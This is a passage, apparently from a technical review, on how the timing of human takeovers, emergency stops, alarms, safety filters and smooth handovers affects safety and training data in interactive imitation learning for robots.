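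*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) uses later versions of the learner to supply missing corrections. Suppose the robot made a poor movement in round 5. By round 20 it has learned from many more corrections, so the program runs the newer policies on the old camera images and records the actions they would take. It accepts a new action only if at least ten later versions roughly agree. Because those versions could all share the same error, the learner does not have to match the new action exactly and may choose any action at least as close to it as the old one was.

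On a real robot that picked two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, this method succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for a policy trained on the same corrections without the robot's own actions. In simulation, Sirius-style weighting did worse than training on corrections alone on all five tasks when each method collected its own data, and on four of five when they shared a dataset. One possible reason is that a robot often acts poorly without triggering a takeover, and Sirius still trains the policy to copy those actions.

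These experiments did not vary the supervisor's delay. Relabelling should help with late takeovers if some corrections elsewhere in the data start early enough to show the right behaviour. If every takeover comes late, the later policies have no such examples to generalise from and may all make the same mistake.

### Learning from how late each takeover was

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), uses the supervisor's own estimate of the delay. It works as follows:

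1. The method assumes that a supervisor adds up the learner's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α. With w = 30, a takeover at step 35 reflects errors made between steps 5 and 35.
2. The supervisor's rating of each takeover on the four-point scale from the previous section (1 for a minor mistake, 4 for a takeover too late to help) serves as α. If the learner drives unsupervised and crashes, the program assigns a 4 automatically.
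3. The program compares segments of driving in pairs. Suppose that one segment ended in a takeover at level 3, while another passed without a takeover under a supervisor with a tolerance of 2. The first must contain more error, because its total exceeded 3 and the other stayed at or below 2. If the quiet segment came from a run with a tolerance of 4, the program draws no conclusion, because the supervisor may have let serious errors pass.
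4. The program fits a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, so that the total costs of the segments agree with these comparisons. If the totals are C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that the first segment is worse is e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂).
5. To keep the costs realistic, the program also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to return the size of the noise.
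6. Finally, the program trains a new policy π to minimise c(s, π(s))² in all states, plus the squared difference between π(s) and the expert's action in states where the expert was in control. (A further term discourages large weights in the network.)

The fourth step spreads blame more fairly than a fixed window does. An action that also occurs in many quiet segments cannot have a high cost, so blame tends to fall on actions that occur mainly before takeovers. The sixth step then guides the learner in states it passed through during the delay, where HG-DAgger has no data.

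Human experts supervised the training on three simulated roads. The table shows how often the trained policies crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Road | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

The LfDI policy also travelled nearly twice as far on the highway, at a slightly lower speed. The gain was smallest at the intersection, where other simulated cars often blocked the road.

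When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own ratings with the level of lateness they had requested, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. The rate was 50% without the extra unsupervised runs, which HG-DAgger cannot use, and 99% without the noise step.

The road experiments had no condition with prompt takeovers, so they do not show how much of the performance lost to delay LfDI recovers. The humanoid experiment allows a rough estimate. With high-delay data, LfDI reached a reward of 3863 and HG-DAgger reached 3344. With low-delay data, HG-DAgger, the simpler method, did better still, reaching 4165. If the datasets are comparable, LfDI recovered a little over 60% of the loss.

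### Emergency stops that come late

Some supervisors can only stop a robot, so the robot has no corrections to copy. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who presses an emergency stop when the learner's action is clearly worse than the best one. They then delayed the stop by a fixed number of steps.

They compared two learning methods. The first, RLIF, gives the learner a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise, so the learner only tries to avoid being stopped. The second, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also penalises the learner for departing from a prior policy, which had learned by copying demonstrations. At each step the learner's reward is in effect

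−φ − ω × KL(π, π₀),

where φ is the chance of a stop, KL measures how much the new policy π differs from the prior policy π₀, and ω sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the policies succeeded as follows:

| Delay | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 16 steps | 39% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |

The rise in RLIF's success between 8 and 16 steps is well within the margin of error, but the collapse at 32 steps is not.

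Pronovost and colleagues do not name the task in this experiment. It was most likely Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently, because they define success only for that game and for a two-legged walking robot. The standard version of Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps per second, so 32 steps would take 0.64 s, less than the 0.8 s delay used earlier as an example for robot supervisors.

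RLIF fails because a late stop penalizes whatever the learner is doing when the stop arrives. The learner has to work out which of the previous 32 actions was at fault, and the signal may be too imprecise for that. The learner can still learn to avoid stops in ways unrelated to the task. In a related experiment, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft if it descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground.

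When the stops are uninformative, RIFT can fall back on its prior policy, which already contains some knowledge of how to land. The learner departs from that policy only where the stops justify it. This protection depends on the quality of the prior policy. When the researchers used one that had learned only from the stops and succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly improved it.

RIFT also worked well when the supervisor missed problems. Even when the supervisor failed to respond on 95% of the steps that called for a stop, the trained policy succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 53% for RLIF. Unnecessary stops did more harm because they end the attempt and leave no record of what would have followed. When they occurred in about 80% of otherwise successful attempts, RIFT's success rate fell to 92%.

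These results measure what the learner has learned by the end of training, not what happens during it. If the spacecraft crashed during the delay, the simulation recorded the stop on the last step. A real robot could learn just as well from late stops and still break something each time.

### Taking over too early

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier takeover can also produce a worse policy. A simulated robot had to open a drawer, pick up an object and put it in its place. The robot could already open the drawer, but the object lay at an unfamiliar angle. The researchers had an expert program take over at one of six fixed steps and finish the task. They then trained a separate policy for each takeover step, using the same number of expert actions each time. The policy trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42% of the time, and the one trained on takeovers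 at step 80 succeeded 78% of the time.

If the expert takes over immediately, much of the expert data covers opening the drawer. Suppose the task takes 200 steps, 60 of them for the grasp, and the researchers can keep 3,000 expert actions. If the expert controls the whole task, the researchers get 15 demonstrations with a total of 900 grasping steps. If the expert takes over at step 80, before the grasp begins, they get 25 demonstrations with a total of 1,500 grasping steps.

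This does not contradict the humanoid result, because Zhu and colleagues delayed the takeover after the learner had begun to make errors, whereas Zhao and colleagues' earliest takeovers came before the learner had done anything wrong. Waiting until step 80 left out behaviour that the learner had already mastered, but waiting until after a failed grasp would leave out the behaviour it needed.

Zhao and colleagues' expert kept control until the end of each attempt. In ordinary human gating, the supervisor hands control back once the robot is safe, so the waste would also be smaller.

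Spencer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied how readily a simulated expert took over from a car. An overly eager expert had to supply more samples because it prevented mistakes the learner could have learned from, while an overly passive one gave the learner too little to learn from. The best results came from an expert between these extremes.

### Alarms that inherit the supervisor's delay

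HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to set a threshold for the learner's uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues train several networks and measure how much the outputs disagree, which they call doubt. The threshold is the average doubt at the moment of takeover across the last quarter of the takeovers in training. They suggest that, after training, a car could use this threshold to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

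If doubt grows while the supervisor is still reacting, this threshold will be too high. This is an inference from the formula and not a measured result. Suppose that doubt is 0.10 when the learner leaves the permitted set and rises by 0.05 per second. With an average delay of 0.8 s, the recorded threshold is

0.10 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14.

An alarm set at 0.14 would go off 0.8 s after the car had left the permitted set. If the person it called needed another 0.8 s to respond, the total delay would be 1.6 s. The last quarter of the takeovers may also be the slowest, because by then the supervisor has come to trust the learner. The bias disappears if doubt stays level, as it might when the networks all make the same mistake, but then the alarm is of little use.

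TimelyDAgger, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, could avoid this bias because it adjusts its threshold according to what the expert does after taking over. It uses robot gating, with an alarm that goes off when the internal signals of a vision-language-action model differ too much from those recorded during successful demonstrations.

After each takeover, a program looks at the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, so the program lowers the threshold. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, the takeover probably came too early, and the program raises it. The update is

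new threshold = old threshold × e^(−βy),

where y is 1 for a late takeover, −1 for an early one and 0 if neither sign appears. With β = 0.1 (an illustrative value), one late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10%.

Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with three other ways of collecting data in 15 combinations of task and robot model, and its policies had the highest success rate in 13. Human gating, which they also tested, did worse than recording complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15. However, a fixed rule rather than a person triggered the takeover in these simulations, always after the robot had failed, and the researchers assumed that the expert program could finish the task from there. The results therefore apply to a supervisor who always waits for a failure. Human gating could do better with a person who anticipates trouble, or worse with one who reacts too late to recover.

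On a real robot that plugged a cable into a board, TimelyDAgger again did best, but human gating came second, ahead of complete demonstrations. After the late takeovers, the expert had to realign the connector and try again, so recovery took up some of the data. The results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

### Choosing the moment

An earlier takeover is normally safer, but HG-DAgger gets the best training data when the takeover happens around the learner's first real mistake, because the corrections can then show how to avoid trouble without repeating what the learner already knows. That mistake usually comes well before the state becomes unrecoverable, so a prompt takeover is good for both safety and training data.

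The two aims conflict when there is very little time for a takeover. A supervisor watching an arm close to someone's hand may have to take over before the arm has done anything wrong, even though some of the resulting data is redundant. Deliberate waiting can also make the data less useful, because if the learner cannot correct itself, the supervisor has missed the chance to show an early correction.

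Researchers can repair data from an early takeover more easily than data from a late one. A program could compare the supervisor's first actions with what the learner would have done and delete the stretch where they agree. The supervisor would still have spent the time, but the learner would not train on redundant examples. After a late takeover, researchers have to guess the missing corrections using interpolation, a later policy or a learned cost. A supervisor using HG-DAgger should therefore take over early when in doubt.

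Other methods respond differently to bad timing. The following comparison is based mostly on how each method uses its data, since the experiments tested only some of these cases:

| Method | If the takeover is late | If the takeover is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Lacks examples of early correction | Trains on redundant examples |
| Spencer and colleagues' window | May treat the first mistakes as good | Treats harmless actions as bad |
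| Sirius | May copy the first mistakes | Discards harmless actions |
| LfDI | Can spread the blame correctly if the rating is accurate | May give harmless actions some of the blame |
| RLIF | Punishes the wrong actions | Punishes harmless actions |
| RIFT | Falls back on the prior policy | Falls back on the prior policy, but loses the rest of the attempt |

Variable delays are harder to correct than constant ones. If a supervisor always took 0.8 s, researchers could move the window back by 0.8 s and blame the right actions. Real delays vary, and the supervisors recorded in *Q-OIL* tended to step in after progress had stalled rather than at a fixed interval after a mistake. With the separate key suggested earlier, researchers could set a different window for each takeover, but they would still have to estimate how long the supervisor took to notice the problem.

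## Tests of measures that give the supervisor more time

A takeover comes in time if the total delay T, from the first cue to the robot's response, is shorter than the time budget B. Engineers can lengthen B by slowing the robot or by making the first cue appear earlier. They can shorten T by adding an alarm or by requiring the supervisor only to stop the robot quickly at first. For the fastest hazards, a machine has to respond first. Most published tests of these measures report how well the trained policy performs, so the measures' effect on timing often has to be estimated.

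### Slower motion

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, limits an arm to 250 mm/s when a technician moves it manually at reduced speed. (ISO published a new edition in 2025.) This limit is a useful benchmark, although it applies to work such as programming and not to a learner that moves the arm by itself.

Even at this speed, the supervisor of the arm half a metre from a shelf would often be too late. On the earlier estimate, 95% of takeovers without a request come within 3.5 s. For all of these to be in time, the speed v must satisfy

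3.5v + v²/(2 × 5) ≤ 0.5,

which gives about 0.14 m/s, the same speed as in the Japanese guidance mentioned earlier. Any equipment delay would lower it further.

Slowing the arm gives the supervisor less extra time than the formula predicts, because people notice an error later when the arm moves slowly, as they did in the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues.

An arm moving at a quarter of its normal speed takes up to four times as long for each attempt. The supervisor therefore has to watch for longer to see the same number of failures, and their attention may fade.

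A slowed policy may also behave differently, so a clean record at low speed is weak evidence of how it will behave at full speed. When Saunders and colleagues slowed down their Atari games, everything in the game slowed down, but liquids still pour and objects still fall at their usual speed around a slowed robot arm. A policy that whips a block out of a Jenga tower cannot do it slowly. If a policy uses its recent motion as an input, slowing it also produces observations unlike those in its training data.

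One way to avoid this mismatch is to demonstrate slow movement where it is needed. Zhai and colleagues describe how their remote operator deliberately slows down to insert a test tube and raises the gripper for extra clearance. A policy that copies such demonstrations should slow down at the same point without anyone changing its speed afterwards.

### Stopping first and correcting afterwards

The short reaction times in the stop-button experiments suggest that stopping a robot takes less time than steering it out of trouble. If the robot is safe when stopped, the supervisor can then take as long as needed to plan the correction.

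*MoE-DAgger* (2026) uses this approach for an arm that pushes objects on a two-level fixture. A program stops the learner, and the arm holds its position until a person has recorded a correction. The person can try more than once, because rejected attempts stay out of the training data. The corrections the researchers kept came to only 113 s of human control for one task and 128 s for the other.

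Some systems also rewind the robot along its path before the person corrects it. *RaC* (2025) describes an earlier system that detects a failure, returns the robot to a previous pose and then lets an operator demonstrate what it should have done. If the robot goes back to a point before its first mistake, a supervisor who took over too late can still demonstrate the early correction that HG-DAgger would have missed.

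*ARMADA* (2025) tested rewinding on physical robots. Its policies' success rates rose by an average of 25.9% over three rounds, more than four times the improvement with Sirius, the method that ignores the robot's actions just before a takeover. The two systems differ in other ways, but rewinding also gave better results in a separate comparison with and without it. The gains were large for hanging a mug on a holder, where Sirius hardly helped. A mug that falls on its side is hard to pick up again, even for a human operator.

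Rewinding moves only the robot, so it cannot undo a collision or a spill, and someone may have to put a fallen mug back by hand. A robot that is always rewound also sees no examples of how to recover, and it will need them if it later works without a supervisor. In *RaC*, the person therefore demonstrates the recovery as a separate skill before correcting the original mistake.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

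Stopping a robot can be dangerous. An arm that stops while tilting a jug keeps pouring, a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Even when an arm can safely stop moving, its gripper must not let go of what it is holding.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied simulated robots that had to abandon a task partway through. An ordinary policy began a forbidden task, then a second policy, trained not to do that task, took over. No person was involved, so the experiment did not measure human reaction time, but it shows what can go wrong after a command to stop. Some policies that refused to switch on a stove when they had control from the start switched it on every time they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot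 was holding.

To prevent this, the researchers trained policies to hold still during the forbidden task, keeping the arm motionless and repeating the gripper's current command. The policy also trains on the original actions for its other tasks. On average across three sets of tasks, it completed the forbidden task after 1.3% of takeovers, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and the researchers recorded no drops or other physical incidents. A simpler method, which trains the policy to do the forbidden task badly, reduced completions to 12.2% but caused incidents in 16.3% of cases. In the two sets of tasks with published figures, training the policy to hold still lowered success on permitted tasks by only one or two percentage points.

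Liu and colleagues used only tasks in which a scripted hold had already proved safe from the states where the takeover would happen. Robot trainers could run the same check before they rely on a stop button. If a task fails the check, they need another fallback, such as setting a jug upright.

### Showing where the robot is about to go

A supervisor normally can't see that the robot is going wrong until it moves. Displaying the robot's planned path gives them an earlier cue, and so more time to take over, without slowing the robot.

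In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, a program predicts where a simulated car will go if the learner repeats its current action. The program draws the predicted path on the screen, and the supervisor takes over if the path leads off the road or into another vehicle.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, applied the idea to a physical robot arm. Their system, PHIL, uses a headset to show the gripper's planned path as coloured dots where the gripper will move. In one task, the robot had to put a carrot in a pot, and the operator could see that the gripper was about to head for the pot without having picked up the carrot. The operator would have taken longer to recognise this mistake from the movement alone.

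The policy plans 30 actions at a time and the arm executes 20 per second, so each preview covers 1.5 s. After every ten actions, a new plan replaces the old one. A bad movement first appears on the display 1.0 to 1.5 s before it happens if the plans stay consistent, but the operator has less than 0.5 s of warning if the mistake appears only in the latest plan.

Suppose an error leaves a time budget of 0.4 s once the arm starts to move the wrong way. A preview could extend this to between 1.4 and 1.9 s. If a supervisor's takeover times average 1.8 s with a standard deviation of 0.9 s, the share of late takeovers would fall from nearly all to between 36% and 62%, which is a large improvement but still far from safe.

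In tests on four tasks, with five corrected attempts per condition, PHIL raised the average success rate of one type of policy from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3%, and that of another from 57.8% to 76.9%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the preview, because PHIL also trains the policy differently. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps planning. The program pairs each rejected plan, A⁻, with the actions the robot then carried out, A⁺, and adds this term to the usual imitation loss:

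−λ log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]).

Here ℓ measures how poorly the policy reproduces a sequence of actions, σ is the logistic function, and λ and β are constants. The term is small when the policy reproduces the correction much better than it reproduces its own rejected plan. It gives the learner some information about mistakes that an early takeover prevents, which would otherwise be missing from the data.

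Jiang and colleagues found that policies trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as policies trained on corrections made after an error. A policy trained on many recoveries may perform one when nothing is wrong.

A preview shows the robot's plan but not how objects will respond. For example, a gripper can follow a perfect path and still let a wet glass slip. The supervisor also has to keep watching the robot while checking the moving path in the preview.

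### Letting the robot call for help

If robot gating works well, it replaces the slowest and least reliable part of T, which is a person noticing a silent failure. But the program that watches the learner can also miss failures or raise false alarms.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) proposed an influential early version. The method trains several copies of the policy and calls for help if their actions disagree too much (novelty) or if the estimated chance of completing the task is too low (risk). The supervisor chooses how often they are willing to help. If they choose 1% of time steps, the program sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of past values. The thresholds therefore depend on how much help is available rather than on how much harm a failure would do.

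Ten people used ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger to supervise three simulated robots threading a ring over a peg. While using ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game until a robot requested help, whereas with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and participants found ThriftyDAgger less demanding and less frustrating. However, a robot that needed help stood still until its turn came, for an average of 26 out of 350 time steps. The study shows that letting robots decide when to request help can save the supervisor effort when waiting is harmless.

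Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a program to predict when an expert would step in. It learns to give high scores to actions the expert would reject and low scores to the expert's own actions. It also spreads high scores back to the states that lead up to a disagreement, so it can call the expert before the learner makes a mistake. As the learner improves, the scores fall and the program calls the expert less often.

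The paper reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, both methods used about 2,000 steps of expert control, but policies trained with the new method succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. In a simpler navigation game, the new method also needed only about a fifth as much expert help.

In these experiments, a trained policy acted as the expert, and no people took part. The policy took control in the same time step as the request, so T was zero. If a person busy with a visual task responded as slowly as the driving model predicts, the MetaDrive learner would take about 21 more actions between the request and the takeover.

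### False alarms and missed failures

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested how reliably such alarms work on a physical two-armed robot. Their program compares the current camera images and the learner's planned actions with stored successful attempts. It hands over control if the images look unfamiliar or if the plan differs too much from what worked in similar scenes. The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations that the learner never trained on.

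The robot had to open the lid of a box. In ten runs, the researchers moved the box by 5 cm so that the robot would fail, and in ten others they left it in place. They also tested two older methods, which they had adapted to their robot:

| Method | Failures missed | Normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 0% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 60% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger | 20% | 90% |

Even with a perfect score in ten runs, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The timing criterion was also lenient, since a handover counted as valid up to 3 s after the failed grasp. A 3 s delay is acceptable for a box lid but too long when the arm is about to hit a shelf.

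AutoIntervene checks the learner five times a second and hands over control only after two bad results in a row, which adds at least 0.2 s to T. The handover can take much longer if the scene looks normal. When the researchers lowered an object so that it looked almost the same to the camera, the program handed over control only after the robot had repeatedly failed to grasp it.

Tang and Zhi also compared automatic with manual switching on seven tasks. After two rounds of training, the average success rate was 80% with automatic switching and 69% with manual, and the operator was in control for 123 s per task instead of 180 s. They attribute the difference to people handing control back too late, so that the learner trained on things it could already do. They did not measure whether people also took over too late.

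### Calling someone who is busy

The main objection to robot gating is that it frees the supervisor to do other work, and the driving studies found that people doing other work take longer to respond. A supervisor who has been writing an email must also work out which robot needs help and why.

Hoque and colleagues include this cost in their measure of the supervisor's burden:

burden = number of calls × (time lost in switching + length of each correction).

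Ten corrections of 5 steps and two corrections of 25 steps both require 50 steps of control. But if each switch adds 20 steps to the burden, the total is 250 steps for the ten short corrections and 90 for the two long ones. A method that hands over control less often, but for longer each time, can therefore be easier for the supervisor.

The best answer to a slow response is for the robot to stop before it calls. Without a stop, the call must come early enough for both the alarm and the person:

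alarm delay + person's response + machine response < B.

If the robot stops by itself, the person's response drops out:

alarm delay + machine response < B.

*MoE-DAgger* gives the supervisor more time by holding the arm still. If a robot cannot safely stop, the alarm has to come earlier. The method of Cai and colleagues is designed to predict mistakes, and TimelyDAgger lowers its alarm threshold after a late takeover. Earlier alarms usually mean more false ones, and many false alarms give a supervisor good reason to treat the next one as less urgent.

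### Automatic stops, force limits and safety filters

A machine can respond faster than any person. An arm moving at 1 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 0.18 m to stop with the 0.08 s controller delay used earlier for a small industrial arm. This is a fifth of the distance it needed with a supervisor.

A safety filter intervenes more gently than an emergency stop. It checks each of the learner's actions and changes only those that would bring the robot too close to harm. A common type, the control barrier function, can limit how fast the robot approaches an obstacle:

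approach speed ≤ α × remaining gap.

If α is 2 per second, the filter lets an arm approach a shelf at 1 m/s from half a metre away but at only 0.2 m/s from 10 cm. If the learner keeps commanding a higher speed, the gap after t seconds is 0.5e^(−2t) metres. After 1.8 s, when the average supervisor takes over, the arm is 1.4 cm from the shelf. Without the filter, it would have hit the shelf after half a second. The filter thus gives the supervisor extra time and slows the robot only near obstacles.

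This calculation assumes that the filter has the correct position of the shelf and that the arm follows its commands exactly. A filter based on distance would not stop a robot from gently picking up the wrong cup. Similarly, force limits would not necessarily prevent a spill.

Automatic protection slowed production in the factory with stop zones. It can also cause false alarms, which Uber had tried to avoid by delaying its car's emergency braking.

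A filter can prevent harm without teaching the learner anything. With HG-DAgger, a learner that the filter stops from hitting a shelf may still head for it in every attempt, because no person has taken over to show it a correction. Researchers could have the system ask the supervisor for a correction each time the filter activates. The supervisor could then respond without hurrying, and the learner would get an example to learn from.

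### One person and several robots

Watching several robots adds a delay, because the supervisor may be looking at the wrong one. If the supervisor checks twelve robots in turn for 2 s each, a robot that fails at a random moment waits about 10 s on average before the supervisor looks at it. With three robots, the average wait is 1.3 s, which would still use up most of the time budget for the slow arm near the shelf.

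In the twelve-robot system of Zhai and colleagues, the floor operator also resets the objects between attempts, so the remote operator can concentrate on corrections. Learning to make these corrections can take weeks or months. The model that predicts takeovers can also put a robot into standby, so the robot does not always have to wait for the floor operator to notice it.

After one or two rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four laboratory tasks, compared with 20% to 55% before. The researchers did not compare this arrangement with other ways of staffing the same robots, so the results do not show how much the division of labour contributed to the improvement.

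The remote operator can also become a bottleneck. Suppose each robot works for an average of ten minutes before it needs help, and each correction takes an average of 30 s. If both times are exponentially distributed, about half of the calls come while the operator is busy, and the average wait is 27 s. A robot in standby above a table can wait that long. Adding a second remote operator would shorten the queue, but it would not help the floor operator notice failures sooner.

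### A smoother handover

A takeover can itself cause an accident. If a robot hand is gripping a drill while the operator's own hand is open, a system that copies the operator's hand directly will open the robot's hand and drop the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, avoid this by copying only how the operator's fingers move after the takeover:

robot's finger position = its position at takeover + the operator's movement since then.

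(The full method also prevents the fingers from colliding and helps them pinch accurately.) If the operator's hand stays still, so does the robot's.

In tests with a drill and a bread clip, direct copying often made the robot drop the object or loosen its grip on the drill's trigger. With the new method, the grip stayed stable in nearly every trial. For the bread clip, the sudden change in the hand's commands at takeover was 99.8% smaller.

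The operators also did better on a task with small parts after taking over. In ten trials, they had to repeat only one grasp, compared with eight under direct copying, and finished in 43 s instead of 53 s. But they pressed the drill's trigger successfully in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under direct copying, because the new method maps fine finger movements slightly differently. Only two operators took part.

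A smooth handover makes more states recoverable because the takeover no longer shakes the object loose, but it does not help the supervisor notice a problem sooner. Other systems do something similar with simpler grippers. PHIL lines up the hand controller with the gripper at takeover, and AutoIntervene keeps the operator's control arms moving in step with the robot's.

A remote operator can also lose the connection just after taking over. In the system for twelve robots, the learner's policy supplies the missing commands during brief gaps. This keeps the movement smooth, but it briefly returns control to the policy that made the mistake. If the gap lasts too long, the robot holds its position until the operator's commands resume.

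### Matching the measure to the hazard

The right measure depends mainly on the time budget. The boundaries below are approximate and assume an attentive supervisor. With a budget of 3 s, a supervisor who takes 1.8 s on average would still be late about 9% of the time, so even in the middle row, a hazard that could injure someone needs an automatic safeguard.

| Time budget | Example | What should act first | What the supervisor can do |
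|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 s | An arm moving at 1 m/s, half a metre from a shelf | A force limit, safety filter or automatic stop, unless slower motion or more distance can lengthen the budget | Correct the robot after it has stopped |
| 0.5 s to about 3 s | The same arm at 0.25 m/s | A supervisor watching one robot with a hand on the stop button, helped by slower motion or a preview of its path | Stop the robot if stopping is safe, then rewind or correct it |
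| More than about 3 s | A robot stuck in a tunnel, or a gripper hovering over a table | A supervisor or an alarm, with one person looking after several robots only if they can wait safely | Take over directly, or wait to see whether the robot recovers |
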